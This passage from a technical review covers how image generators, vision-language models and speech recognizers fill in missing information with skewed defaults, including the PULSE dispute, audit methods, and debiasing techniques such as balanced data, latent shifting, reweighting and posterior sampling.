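The paper concludes that Western and Chinese models have broadly similar biases, but the similarity is mainly in their averages. The four Western models showed women in an average of 38% of their pictures and the Chinese models in 47%. Individual models differed far more, with SANA at 95% and Proteus at 3%, so a developer's location is a poor guide to its model's bias.

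The audit also found that some combinations of attributes were rare or missing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed women in 17% of its pictures, Black people in 14% and people under 40 in 97%. If these traits were independent, 2.3% of the pictures would show Black women under 40, but only 0.6% did. Four of the models produced no pictures of Black women under 40.

Small changes to the prompt changed the gender balance of the people shown. Kolors showed women in 46% of pictures for the English prompt but in 0.3% for a Chinese one, though neither mentioned gender. Adding a negative emotion such as "sad" or "angry" produced more men across the models. An auditor who tests one wording in one language may therefore miss most of a skew.

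### Whose living room appears when no country is named

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural defaults in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and compared each with versions that named a country, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. If naming a country changes little, the default is probably already close to that country.

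The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, with an average distance of 0.21 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The United Kingdom came next at 0.24 to 0.35, while Finland reached 0.47. These distances compare the prompts after the systems had silently rewritten them. Distances between the finished pictures correlated only loosely with the prompt distances, at 0.27 to 0.50.

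The default prompts and the American ones were both in English, which could explain part of the result. Language can't explain all of it, because Germany, with prompts in German, came third, ahead of Australia and India, which had prompts in English. The study also doesn't establish what share of weddings or meals look American when the prompt names no country, since that would require someone to label the pictures.

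Training data is a plausible source of the default. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three large English-language collections. Of the captions that mentioned a place, 48% mentioned one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% one in Africa and 1.8% one in South America. Captions that mention no place could accompany images from a different mix of places, and these captions may matter more for prompts that don't mention a place.

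Naming a country may only replace one default with another. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that two models given only "USA" mostly produced images of dense cities, although they could often draw distinct places when the prompt named a state. In the tests by Urman and colleagues, all three systems added winter details such as snow and birch trees to Finnish prompts, even those about advertising or politics. Some defaults are unrelated to geography. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney falls back on a narrow range of stock images when a prompt is vague and contains terms it does not recognize.

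### Descriptions of people whose sex is not visible

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in text. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four of these models 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations. An image generator made the pictures, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender.

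When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The researchers then told the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table gives the range of results across the four models.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Pictures labeled "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | 26% | 100% |
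| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

The most-likely rule, applied to the US workforce, would label every chef male and every hairdresser female. The models labeled nearly all of both male, so they were not simply following job statistics. No model made the opposite error of labeling most workers female in an occupation dominated by men. When the person's gender was clear, the models reported it accurately.

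Part of the skew may come from the pictures. If the generator tended to give faceless figures a masculine build, "male" would be a guess from weak evidence, and a single annotator might not have noticed. The one-word question also ruled out "cannot tell", so the answers show which gender a model guesses but not how often it would guess if that option were allowed.

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models that choice, though with furniture and other household objects instead of people. In simulated rooms, they placed one object so that it hid some or nearly all of another, then asked multiple-choice questions about the hidden object's position, distance or size. Every question included the option "Cannot determine", which was the correct answer when less than 5% of the hidden object remained visible.

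| Model | Correct when the picture settles the answer | "Cannot determine" when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63% | 8% |
| Random choice | 32% | 23% |

The bottom three models chose "Cannot determine" less often than random choice would have. GPT-5-mini had the best score on answerable questions and one of the worst on unanswerable ones, so it would have done well on an ordinary accuracy test. A prompt that told it to check whether the object was visible raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8% to 30%, but lowered its score on answerable ones from 66% to 55%. The model became more cautious in general, even when the answer was in plain view.

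### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech recognition programs can write sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each clip twice, looked for transcripts that differed and were longer than what the person had said, and checked these by hand. When one speaker said only a few words about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in one run and one about egg wash in the other.

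Invented passages appeared in 1.4% of the clips, with a rate of 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. The true rate is probably higher, because comparing two runs misses any invention that appears in both.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses caused the inventions. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the others. But within each group, the clips with inventions had only slightly more silence than the rest (42% against 41% for speakers with aphasia).

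Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested the effect of pauses more directly by inserting silence into recordings. In the most extreme case, lengthening each clip by a quarter roughly quadrupled a small Whisper model's error rate for speakers with African accents but barely changed the rate for Canadians. The gap did not keep growing with longer silences.

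Accent also mattered when no silence was added. The larger Whisper-large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words per 100 spoken in Indian accents, compared with about one per 100 in US accents. Most were repetitions or small grammatical words, and about 9% changed the meaning. Five newer systems built around large language models inserted fewer than 3.1 per 100 for Indian accents, so a system with a stronger language model doesn't necessarily insert more words.

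In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper on 187 clips for which it had previously invented text, and it did so again for only 12. Systems from five other companies invented no text on these clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But choosing clips on which Whisper had failed favored its competitors. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on company earnings calls, and all seven invented text, at rates from 21% to 44%. These rates don't measure how often the models invent text in everyday use, because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed.

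Silence is the simplest test of a speech recognizer, because the correct transcript is empty. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) gave 42 clips of room noise to Whisper-large-v3, which wrote words for 26 of them (62%). A version that other developers had trained to output nothing for silence wrote words for only seven, but it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. Testing on silence alone would have favored that version without revealing how much speech it deleted. The trade-off is avoidable. A version that Zolkepli trained on both silence and spoken phrases wrote words for one silent clip and recovered 83% of the phrases.

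### A matched-input test

Word error rate, the standard accuracy measure for transcripts, encourages guessing. It counts a missing word and a wrong word as one error each, so a wrong guess at an unclear word scores no worse than leaving the word out. A fairer test, which any team can run on descriptions or transcripts, pairs every ambiguous input with a clear one and counts "cannot tell" as the correct answer to the ambiguous one.

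1. Collect clear inputs with known answers, such as photographs of 50 women and 50 men at work, or recordings from several accent groups.
2. Make an ambiguous copy of each. Cover the parts of the photograph that show the person's sex, or replace a word with noise. Ask several people who have not seen or heard the original to confirm that they can't tell.
3. Cover something irrelevant in the clear version too. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers blanked out table cells to create unanswerable questions. A simple program could identify these with over 99% accuracy without reading the question.
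4. Tell the model that "cannot tell" or "inaudible" is an allowed answer, and run every input ten times. Also ask for a free description, since a model may handle the two requests differently.
5. Score the clear and ambiguous inputs separately. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of questions about videos, has a useful rule for hedged answers: "I'm not sure, but probably a man" would count as a guess.
6. Report both scores for each group, along with the direction of the guesses.

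Suppose a model answers "cannot tell" in 600 of the 1,000 runs on ambiguous photographs and guesses in the other 400, of which half show women. If 90% of its guesses are "male" for both sexes, it mislabels women 180 times and men 20 times. The team can count these errors because it knows who is in each photograph. It also scores the model on clear photographs, because a model that always answered "cannot tell" would get every ambiguous photograph right and every clear one wrong.

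For text-to-image models, the clear prompt ("a wedding in Peru") includes a detail that the ambiguous prompt ("a wedding") omits. The clear prompt tests whether the model can draw a Peruvian wedding. If the system responds to the ambiguous prompt by asking which country the user means, the team records the response as "cannot tell". Otherwise, the team labels the pictures and calculates the total variation distance between the distribution of labels and a target distribution it chose beforehand.

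This takes many pictures. If the target is equal shares for two groups, a balanced model would still score, by chance, about 0.09 on average with 20 pictures and about 0.01 with 1,000.

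## Finding the cause of a skew

An audit can show that a model favors some groups without showing why. The cause may be the training pictures, the rule for choosing an output, the algorithm that carries out the rule, or the wording of a request. A developer who changes the wrong one will leave the skew in place. In June 2020, PULSE turned a photograph of Obama into a portrait of a white man, which set off a public argument about the cause of the skew.

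### The dispute over PULSE

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in tweets that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mostly white faces. He added that the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African. He later denied having said that data is the only cause, and also named the features a model works from, its architecture, its objective function and how people deploy it. But he argued that data is the primary source because modern networks learn their own features, and he thought PULSE's bias clearly came from its data.

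Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." In a conference tutorial that month, she said many people now understood that datasets need to be more diverse but had stopped there, and that they could not ignore social and structural problems (quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*, 2020). Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test PULSE on people of color was astounding and probably reflected who gets to build such systems.

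These claims are compatible with LeCun's because he was explaining why a program drew a white face, while Gebru and Raji were asking why people built, tested and released it as they did. Experiments on the model can test only his explanation.

Other critics disputed LeCun's technical explanation. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, pointed out that systems often amplify a small bias in their data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a program trained on the whole US population would make almost everyone look white if it minimized squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimized absolute error. The error measure does matter, but a simple case suggests the opposite effect. Suppose 80% of the faces that fit an input have a skin brightness of 200 and 20% have a brightness of 80. Squared error is lowest at the average, 176, and absolute error is lowest at the median,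 200, the same result as if the minority were absent.

Mario Klingemann blamed the skew on PULSE's search method. Using the same StyleGAN model and pixelated photograph, he ran his own search from different random starting points and got more faces that did not look white. PULSE's developers also tried many random starting points, but reported that this did not seem to help. Neither he nor they gave counts. The two results could both be right if the starting point matters less than how far the search can move from the faces StyleGAN normally produces. PULSE stays close to those faces. Its developers acknowledged that other people had found more varied faces further out, although they themselves generally got unrealistic pictures when they loosened the limits.

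A fourth explanation was mode collapse, in which a generative adversarial network stops producing some kinds of picture found in its training data. According to Fabian Offert's essay *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* (Zentralwerkstatt), the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and the artist Tom White thought this was the likely cause. Offert added that the training photographs were more diverse than one would guess from PULSE's results.

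### Testing the generator on its own

Mode collapse is the easiest of these explanations to test, because it concerns what the generator produces without an input photograph. An auditor can use one classifier to label the training pictures and a large sample of these outputs, then compare how often each label appears in the two sets. *Seeing what a GAN Cannot Generate* applies this approach to objects in scenes, using a network to label the objects in real and generated pictures and find which kinds the generator omitted.

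For PULSE, only the output side of this comparison is available. About 73% of the faces StyleGAN generated without an input image looked white, but this is evidence of collapse only if the share in the training photographs, counted the same way, was clearly lower.

Studies of other face generators have had mixed results. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) controlled the racial mix of the training data and found that the generated faces preserved it. *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (Jain, 2020) found that generated pictures were much less diverse than the training data. Both findings could be true of the same generator if it preserved each group's share but showed fewer kinds of people within each group.

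Maluleke and colleagues also found that truncation made racial imbalances worse. Truncation improves image quality by keeping the latent vectors close to the average, where the generator is most reliable. The same trained generator can therefore look faithful or skewed depending on the truncation setting, so auditors should count its outputs at the setting the product uses. Choosing that setting by human ratings is risky because the study's annotators consistently preferred generated images of white people to those of Black people. A developer who tunes for ratings could add a skew without changing the data.

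### An experiment with cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues used pictures of cats and dogs to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the search. They trained three StyleGAN2 generators on collections with 20%, 50% and 80% cats, and gave each test set the same mix as the training data. They shrank the test pictures to 8×8 pixels and restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, using the same generator for both. Their comparison on human faces, which includes the Obama photograph, is weaker evidence about the search because the two methods used different generators.

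| Cats in training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | Cats among outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 5% |
| 20% | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 18% |
| 50% | PULSE | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 | 52% |
| 50% | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 | 53% |
| 80% | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 99.5% |
| 80% | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 | 84% |

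Which cause looks more important depends on the measure. With training data that was 20% cats, PULSE had a group-change rate of 81% for cats and 2% for dogs, a gap of 79 percentage points. Balancing the training data nearly closed the gap, while switching to posterior sampling on the original data only reduced it to 44 points. An auditor who wants equal rates for every group would side with LeCun. So would an auditor who looks at the face benchmark, where balanced training data roughly halved DDRM's race changes.

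PULSE cut the share of cats from 20% to 5%, while posterior sampling with the same generator and data left it at 18%. An auditor who wants the outputs to match the population would therefore attribute the skew to PULSE's search. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because PULSE made fewer errors in total (111, against 129 for posterior sampling).

Mode collapse could still explain PULSE's result if the generator had trouble drawing cats. To check, Jalal and colleagues had the generator trained on 20% cats make 200 pictures, then shrank them and restored them with each method. The generator could produce all of these pictures, since it had just made them, and 60 showed cats. PULSE still turned 48 of the 60 cats into dogs, and only 4 of the 140 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling turned 11 cats into dogs and 14 dogs into cats. Cats made up 30% of the generator's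 pictures but 8% of PULSE's restorations of them, so the loss came from PULSE's search.

This supports Klingemann's general point but doesn't show which step in PULSE's search causes the loss. It also doesn't rule out mode collapse in the face model, a different generator trained on different pictures.

### Why seeking the likeliest answer amplifies a majority

A rule that always outputs the most likely completion will output it every time, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. If the input contains no information about the group, a majority of 80% becomes 100% of the outputs. For a majority with share p, the rule outputs the minority only if the appearance in the input is more than p/(1 − p) times as common in the minority as in the majority. This threshold was 4 in the earlier example with 1,000 people, and it rises to 9 for a 90% majority and 19 for a 95% majority. A heavily blurred picture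 rarely gives such strong evidence, so nearly every output shows the majority.

PULSE's results can come close to those of a rule that always picks the most likely picture, although PULSE doesn't calculate which picture that is. Jalal and colleagues also shrank the pictures to a single pixel, which leaves almost no information about the animal. With 80% cats in the training data, PULSE turned all 125 dogs into cats and none of the 500 cats into dogs, exactly as the rule would. With 80% dogs in the training data, it matched the rule less closely, turning 113 of 125 cats into dogs and 58 of 500 dogs into cats. A perfect posterior sampler trained on the same data would make about 100 errors on each animal, and Jalal and colleagues' sampler made 102 and 106.

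With equal shares, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the rule favors neither group. This explains why PULSE appeared unbiased after balanced training. That result doesn't show that the data was the whole problem, because the search would still amplify any remaining imbalance. For example, a collection balanced by race may contain few people with headscarves.

The most-likely rule can also favor a minority, because it compares individual pictures, not groups. Suppose group A's 80% is spread evenly over 100 faces, or 0.8% each, while group B's 20% is spread evenly over 10 faces, or 2% each. If the input fits all of them equally well, the rule will always output a face from group B. Something similar may have happened in the face benchmark, where PULSE was trained on balanced data but almost all the faces it generated from averaged faces fell under two of the seven racial labels.

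### Why posterior samplers can lose the rarer alternative

Posterior sampling avoids this amplification only if the program draws from the true posterior. Practical programs approximate it, and some approximations make them follow the most-likely rule again.

RED-Diff, a restoration method built on a diffusion model, is one example. It belongs to a family of methods that fit a distribution q to the posterior by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Bai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching*, trace its collapse to one missing term. The divergence has two parts:

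KL = −(average of log p(x|y) over the outputs) − (entropy of q)

The first part is smallest when every output is the most likely picture. Entropy measures how spread out the outputs are, so subtracting it rewards variety. RED-Diff represents its answer as a single point, whose entropy can't change, so only the first part affects the result.

For an input with an 80% chance of group A and a 20% chance of group B, the first part of the divergence is 0.22 for a program that always outputs A and 0.50 for one that outputs the correct mix. Lower is better, so the program that always outputs A scores better if entropy is ignored. The full divergence subtracts entropy, which is 0 for the first program and 0.50 for the second. The results are 0.22 and 0, so the correct mix scores better.

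Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) has a different flaw. At each denoising step, the program should score how well the input fits each clean picture that the current noisy one could become, then average the scores. To save time, DPS averages the clean pictures first and scores only the average. Suppose the noisy picture could become a face with a brightness of 80 or 200, and the input indicates 80. The face at 80 fits the input well, but the average, at 140, fits badly.

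Bai and colleagues note that this error is largest in the early steps and accumulates. Those steps also determine a picture's broad features, so the error could affect which group a face ends up in.

A sampler can produce varied outputs and still be inaccurate. RLSD, another method in the comparison, adds a term that pushes outputs apart. In two-dimensional tests where the correct answer had several clusters, RLSD's outputs disagreed with the input in one case and fitted the prior poorly in another. RED-Diff missed some clusters, and only Bai and colleagues' own method recovered them all.

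### A test with a known answer

An auditor can't check a sampler against the true posterior for a real photograph, because nobody knows it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an artificial problem whose posterior can be calculated. Each original is a list of 16 numbers. The first two fall into one of two clusters, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the input contains measurements of only the other 14. The input gives no information about the cluster, so a correct sampler should place about 20% of its outputs in the less likely one.

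The table compares 500 outputs from each method with 500 correct draws at the lower of two noise levels. The mismatch score measures how poorly the outputs fit the true posterior.

| Method | Average error | Mismatch score | Recovered both clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG-Diff, separate runs | 1.07 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Correct draws | 1.13 | 0.35 | Yes |
| DiffPIR | 1.20 | 0.50 | Yes |
| DDRM | 1.08 | 0.51 | Yes |
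| RED-Diff | 1.11 | 1.57 | No |
| FPS, single run | 1.21 | 1.77 | No |

RED-Diff's average error was slightly lower than that of the correct draws, so an accuracy test would not have revealed its collapse.

FPS and MCG-Diff each work with a set of candidates. Taking the best candidate from each of many separate runs gave much better results than taking all the outputs from one run, lowering the mismatch score from 1.77 to 0.96 for FPS and from 1.09 to 0.28 for MCG-Diff. Candidates from one run can descend from the same few earlier candidates, so an auditor who wants 500 independent outputs should run the program 500 times.

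The mismatch score can miss wrong proportions between clusters. It uses the slope of the posterior around each output, and inside a well-separated cluster that slope hardly depends on the cluster's share. A sampler that split its outputs evenly between clusters could score well even if the correct shares were unequal. On real MRI data, RED-Diff had the best mismatch score of five methods. The scans may have allowed few plausible reconstructions, or the score may have missed alternatives that RED-Diff failed to produce. For a known-answer test, counting the outputs in each cluster is safer.

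Success on this problem also doesn't guarantee success on faces. DDRM recovered both clusters here but seems to have exaggerated a white majority in the face benchmark. The test is easy in one respect, because the measured numbers are unrelated to the cluster. A sampler that misjudges the input, as DPS does, could still recover both clusters here and fail on a face whose blurred pixels contain weak evidence of race.

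### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can separate these causes by changing one part of a system while keeping the inputs, the classifier and the number of runs the same. The output rule and the sampler need separate tests. The output rule is the intended way of choosing a completion, such as taking the most likely one or drawing one at random, and the sampler is the algorithm and settings that carry out that rule.

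Each test should report both group-change rates and output shares, because the two measures pointed to different causes in the cats-and-dogs results. The training data and the output rule also interact, so one comparison isn't enough to show how much of the skew comes from each. Changing the rule changed the share of cats a lot when cats were 20% of the training data, but hardly at all when they were 50%. If the budget allows, the auditor should test all four combinations of two datasets and two rules, with more than one training run per dataset, because models trained on the same pictures can differ.

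Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model, but they can usually change the prompt. The effect can be large, as when Kolors was prompted in Chinese instead of English. If a product rewrites prompts, the auditor should record the rewritten version if it is visible.

| Change only | If the skew changes | If the skew stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The data, for example by giving each group an equal share | The training mix is a cause. The output rule may also amplify it, so repeat the test with another rule. | Compare the generator's free outputs with the new training data. If a group is missing, suspect mode collapse or truncation. If not, suspect the output rule or the sampler. |
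| The output rule, for example from the likeliest completion to random draws | The old rule distorted the shares. Any skew that remains may come from the prior or from an inaccurate sampler. | The input may settle the attribute, the prior may strongly favor one group, or the supposedly random sampler may have collapsed. Run a known-answer test. |
| The sampler, for example its algorithm, starting points or truncation | At least one of the samplers doesn't follow the intended rule. A known-answer test can help show which. | The data or the rule is the more likely cause, although two samplers can share the same error. |
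| The prompt, for example its language or whether it names a group | The skew depends on how the model, or a program that rewrites prompts, links words to groups. If naming a group makes it appear, the model can draw that group. | The model may ignore that part of the prompt or be unable to draw the group. Check the free outputs and the training data. |

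## Changing what the model fills in

A developer can address a skew by changing the training data, the training procedure, the finished generator, the weight each group gets, the way the program draws a completion, or what someone adds to the input. These changes don't substitute for one another. For example, even a perfect posterior sampler will reproduce whatever imbalance the training data put into the prior.

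### Balancing the training data

The most direct way to change the prior is to change who appears in the training pictures. Developers can collect more pictures of rare groups, discard pictures of common ones, or show the rare ones more often during training (oversampling). In the face benchmark, training on balanced data roughly halved how often DDRM changed a person's race, but lowered PULSE's rate only from 65% to 59%.

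Collecting pictures is expensive because someone has to label them, and retraining adds to the cost. Laszkiewicz and colleagues could not reuse existing models, which did badly on FairFace's different crops and camera angles, so they retrained every model for each dataset. This took 150,000 steps for the posterior sampler, 300,000 for pSp's encoder and 500,000 for DDRM's diffusion model.

Balancing a dataset by discarding or repeating photographs works poorly when a group is very rare. Only about ten of UnfairFace's 20,000 photographs show Southeast Asian people, so discarding photographs until all seven groups were equal would leave about 70. Oversampling would keep all 20,000, but each of the ten Southeast Asian photographs would have to appear about 286 times in every 20,000 training images. The model might then memorize ten people instead of learning how Southeast Asian faces vary.

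A typical failure is to balance one label and forget the rest, such as headscarves or age.

### Changing the training procedure

*Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models* (Tanjim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents the method that the face benchmark calls fair-pSp. The researchers had noticed that pSp removed eyeglasses plainly visible in its input. The StyleGAN2 generator could draw glasses, so the fault lay in the encoder, the network that calculates the latent vector. The encoder was trained on CelebA-HQ, where about 5% of people wear glasses, and it gave similar vectors to people with and without them.

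Tanjim and colleagues left the generator alone and made three additions to the encoder's training.

1. Stratified sampling fills each training batch with equal numbers of people with and without the attribute. The program also shifts, scales and mirrors the pictures so that repeats are not identical.
2. A contrastive loss pulls the latent vectors of people in the same class together and pushes different classes apart.
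3. A classifier looks at each generated face, and the encoder pays a penalty if the classifier doesn't find the right attribute.

For picture i, the contrastive loss is the average, over every other picture p of the same class in the batch, of:

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₓ exp(zᵢ·zₓ/τ) ]

Here z is a latent vector scaled to length one, the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is small when picture i lies closer to its own class than to the rest.

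The table gives the super-resolution results. The numbers are the scores, out of 100, that a separate classifier gave the correct label for people who have the attribute.

| Attribute | Share of photographs | Original pSp | Balanced batches only | Plus contrastive loss | Plus classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4.9% | 15 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Baldness | 2.4% | 64 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
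| Hat | 3.6% | 23 | 61 | 62 | 78 | 81 |

Balanced batches produced most of the improvement, although hats also needed the classifier. Scores for people without the attribute barely fell, staying above 97, and the pictures were as close to the originals as before.

Tanjim and colleagues did not test race. Laszkiewicz and colleagues adapted the method to seven racial labels, and the gain was smaller. On UnfairFace, the additions lowered pSp's rate of race changes from 56% to 46%, while plain pSp trained on balanced data had a rate of 37%. A likely reason for the smaller gain is that the generator was also trained on UnfairFace this time. Better training of the encoder can't help much if the generator was trained on very few Southeast Asian faces.

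Even the ten-point gain may overstate the improvement. The FairFace classifier supplied the training penalty and was also used to evaluate the results, so the encoder may have learned to produce faces that score well on this classifier. An auditor should use a different classifier for evaluation, as Tanjim and colleagues did.

Correcting one attribute also doesn't correct others. When the original showed a bald man with glasses, training for either attribute did not restore the other. Tanjim and colleagues suggest merging attributes into combined classes, but ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 classes.

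### Shifting a finished generator

A developer who can't retrain a generator can still change which latent vectors go into it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) does this with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ.

1. They generated 50,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for an attribute.
2. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring faces and found the flat boundary that best separates their latent vectors. The direction at right angles to this boundary is n.
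3. They moved random vectors to the side they wanted: z′ = z − (n·z)n + αn. The subtraction puts z on the boundary, and the last term moves it a fixed distance to one side.
4. They discarded vectors whose faces the classifier still put in the wrong group. They then fitted a distribution to the remaining vectors for each group and drew equally many faces from each.

Their imbalance score is 0 when two groups have equal shares. For Black and non-Black faces it was 0.576 in the training photographs, 0.603 in the generator's ordinary output, and 0.0003 after the shift. The method also worked on combinations of attributes. For race and age together (Black or not, young or old), the score fell from 0.662 to 0.003.

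The same measurements help with the dispute over PULSE, which used an earlier StyleGAN trained on the same photographs. Converted into shares, the scores for white faces imply that StyleGAN2 generated white faces only about two percentage points more often than they appeared in its training data. At least for this later model, most of the imbalance came from the data and little from mode collapse.

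The method takes little compute and needs no training data, but it relies entirely on the classifier, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. If the classifier recognizes only some Black faces as Black, the balanced output will include only Black faces of that kind. *FairStyle* (2022) instead adjusts channels inside StyleGAN2, which takes minutes.

Generating a balanced set of random faces is also easier than restoring a photograph, because a restored face has to match the input. Pushing a vector across a boundary may break that match. Jalal and colleagues write that they do not know how to use Tan and colleagues' method for restoration.

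It can still supply test pictures. Tan and colleagues shrank their balanced faces to 32×32 pixels and restored them with PULSE, which changed the race of 76% of the Black faces, 34% of the Asian faces and 0.5% of the white faces. PULSE also left out the glasses for 90% of the people who wore them.

### Weighting the groups

A developer who wants representation demographic parity (RDP) can achieve it by weighting the groups. Jalal and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist. When there are more than two groups, finding those weights takes work, and equal weights usually fail because some groups are harder to tell apart than others.

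Write wᵢ for the weight of group i and p(y|i) for how often someone from that group produces the input y. The group's success rate is then the average, over the inputs its members produce, of:

wᵢ p(y|i) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(y|j)

Suppose a blurred face can look one of three ways, and that groups B and C resemble each other more than either resembles A.

| Group | First look | Second look | Third look | Success rate, equal weights | Success rate, weights of 22%, 39% and 39% |
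|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 56% | 44% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 41% | 44% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 44% |

Jalal and colleagues don't give a recipe for finding the weights, but their proof contains a step that a developer can repeat.

1. Start with equal weights, restore a set of labeled photographs, and measure each group's success rate.
2. Divide the highest rate by the lowest and call the result r.
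3. Multiply the weight of every group whose rate is at most √r times the lowest by the fourth root of r, then rescale the weights so they add up to one.
4. Measure again, and stop when the remaining differences are within the margin of error.

In the example, r is 1.35, so the weights of B and C rise by 8% before rescaling. One rate falls from 56% to 54%, and the other rises from 41% to 42%. These steps are safe but small, and a developer could start with larger ones.

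Jalal and colleagues propose applying the weights by training a generator on the reweighted population. A developer could also leave the model unchanged, draw many completions of each photograph, label them, and pick one at random using the new weights. This takes many draws per photograph because a small set may contain no face from a rare group, which reweighting can't fix.

Either way, someone has to label the groups, because each weight applies to a group. The person in the input doesn't need a label, since the program weighs all the groups that could have produced the input.

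### Drawing from the posterior

Changing the sampler removes amplification without any group labels. Jalal and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats one update thousands of times:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ [ s(xₜ; σₜ) − Aᵀ(Axₜ − y)/σₜ² ] + √(2γₜ) ξₜ

- xₜ is the picture after t steps, and γₜ is the step size.
- s(xₜ; σₜ) comes from a trained network. It gives the direction in which the picture becomes more probable under the prior, after blurring the prior with noise of size σₜ.
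- Axₜ − y is the difference between the degraded picture and the input. Aᵀ spreads this difference back over the full-size picture, and the minus sign reduces it. The smaller σₜ is, the more strictly the picture has to match.
- ξₜ is fresh random noise.

In the null-space example, the input sets the average brightness of a block of four pixels at 25. If the current block averages 27, the matching term lowers all four pixels by the same amount. Because it always shifts them equally, differences within the block can come only from the network and the random noise.

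Given enough small steps, the noise makes the program visit each region of possible pictures in proportion to its probability, rather than search for the most likely picture. Without the noise, the updates would climb to the nearest peak of the posterior and stay there.

The main drawback is time. Jalal and colleagues used 6,933 steps for faces, lowering σ from 348 to 0.01. With StyleGAN2 they used 1,500 steps and updated the latent vector and the generator's noise inputs instead of the pixels. The benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, which used smaller faces, needed about 3,000 steps, compared with about 20 for DDRM. But on the unbalanced data, DDRM changed race about twice as often.

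Laszkiewicz and colleagues also describe the sampler's pictures as blurry, but the sampler ranked second on their own sharpness index, behind PULSE and ahead of pSp and DDRM. It did worse on LPIPS, partly because a random draw differs from the original wherever the input doesn't determine the result.

The method also needs tuning. For their StyleGAN2 version, Jalal and colleagues chose the final noise level that worked best, which for the smallest inputs was a tenth of the level for the larger ones. A developer who tunes for attractive pictures could bring back the collapse that sampling was meant to prevent, so the known-answer test should come after tuning.

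### Reference photographs

Users can also supply evidence that the input lacks. If r is a clear photograph of the same person, the model can replace its prior over all faces with a prior that depends on r:

p(x | y, r) ∝ p(y | x) p(x | r)

This costs the user a second photograph and some privacy.

However, a model may not follow the reference it is given. The portrait editors in the 5,040-image audit received a sharp photograph of each person and still changed some people's race. A model also needs training that rewards it for keeping what the reference shows.

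A model can also fail in the opposite way, by following the reference too closely. An auditor can test for this by pairing a blurred photograph of one person with a reference photograph of another. If the output shows the second person but still matches the input when downscaled, the identity came from the reference.

### Written descriptions of appearance

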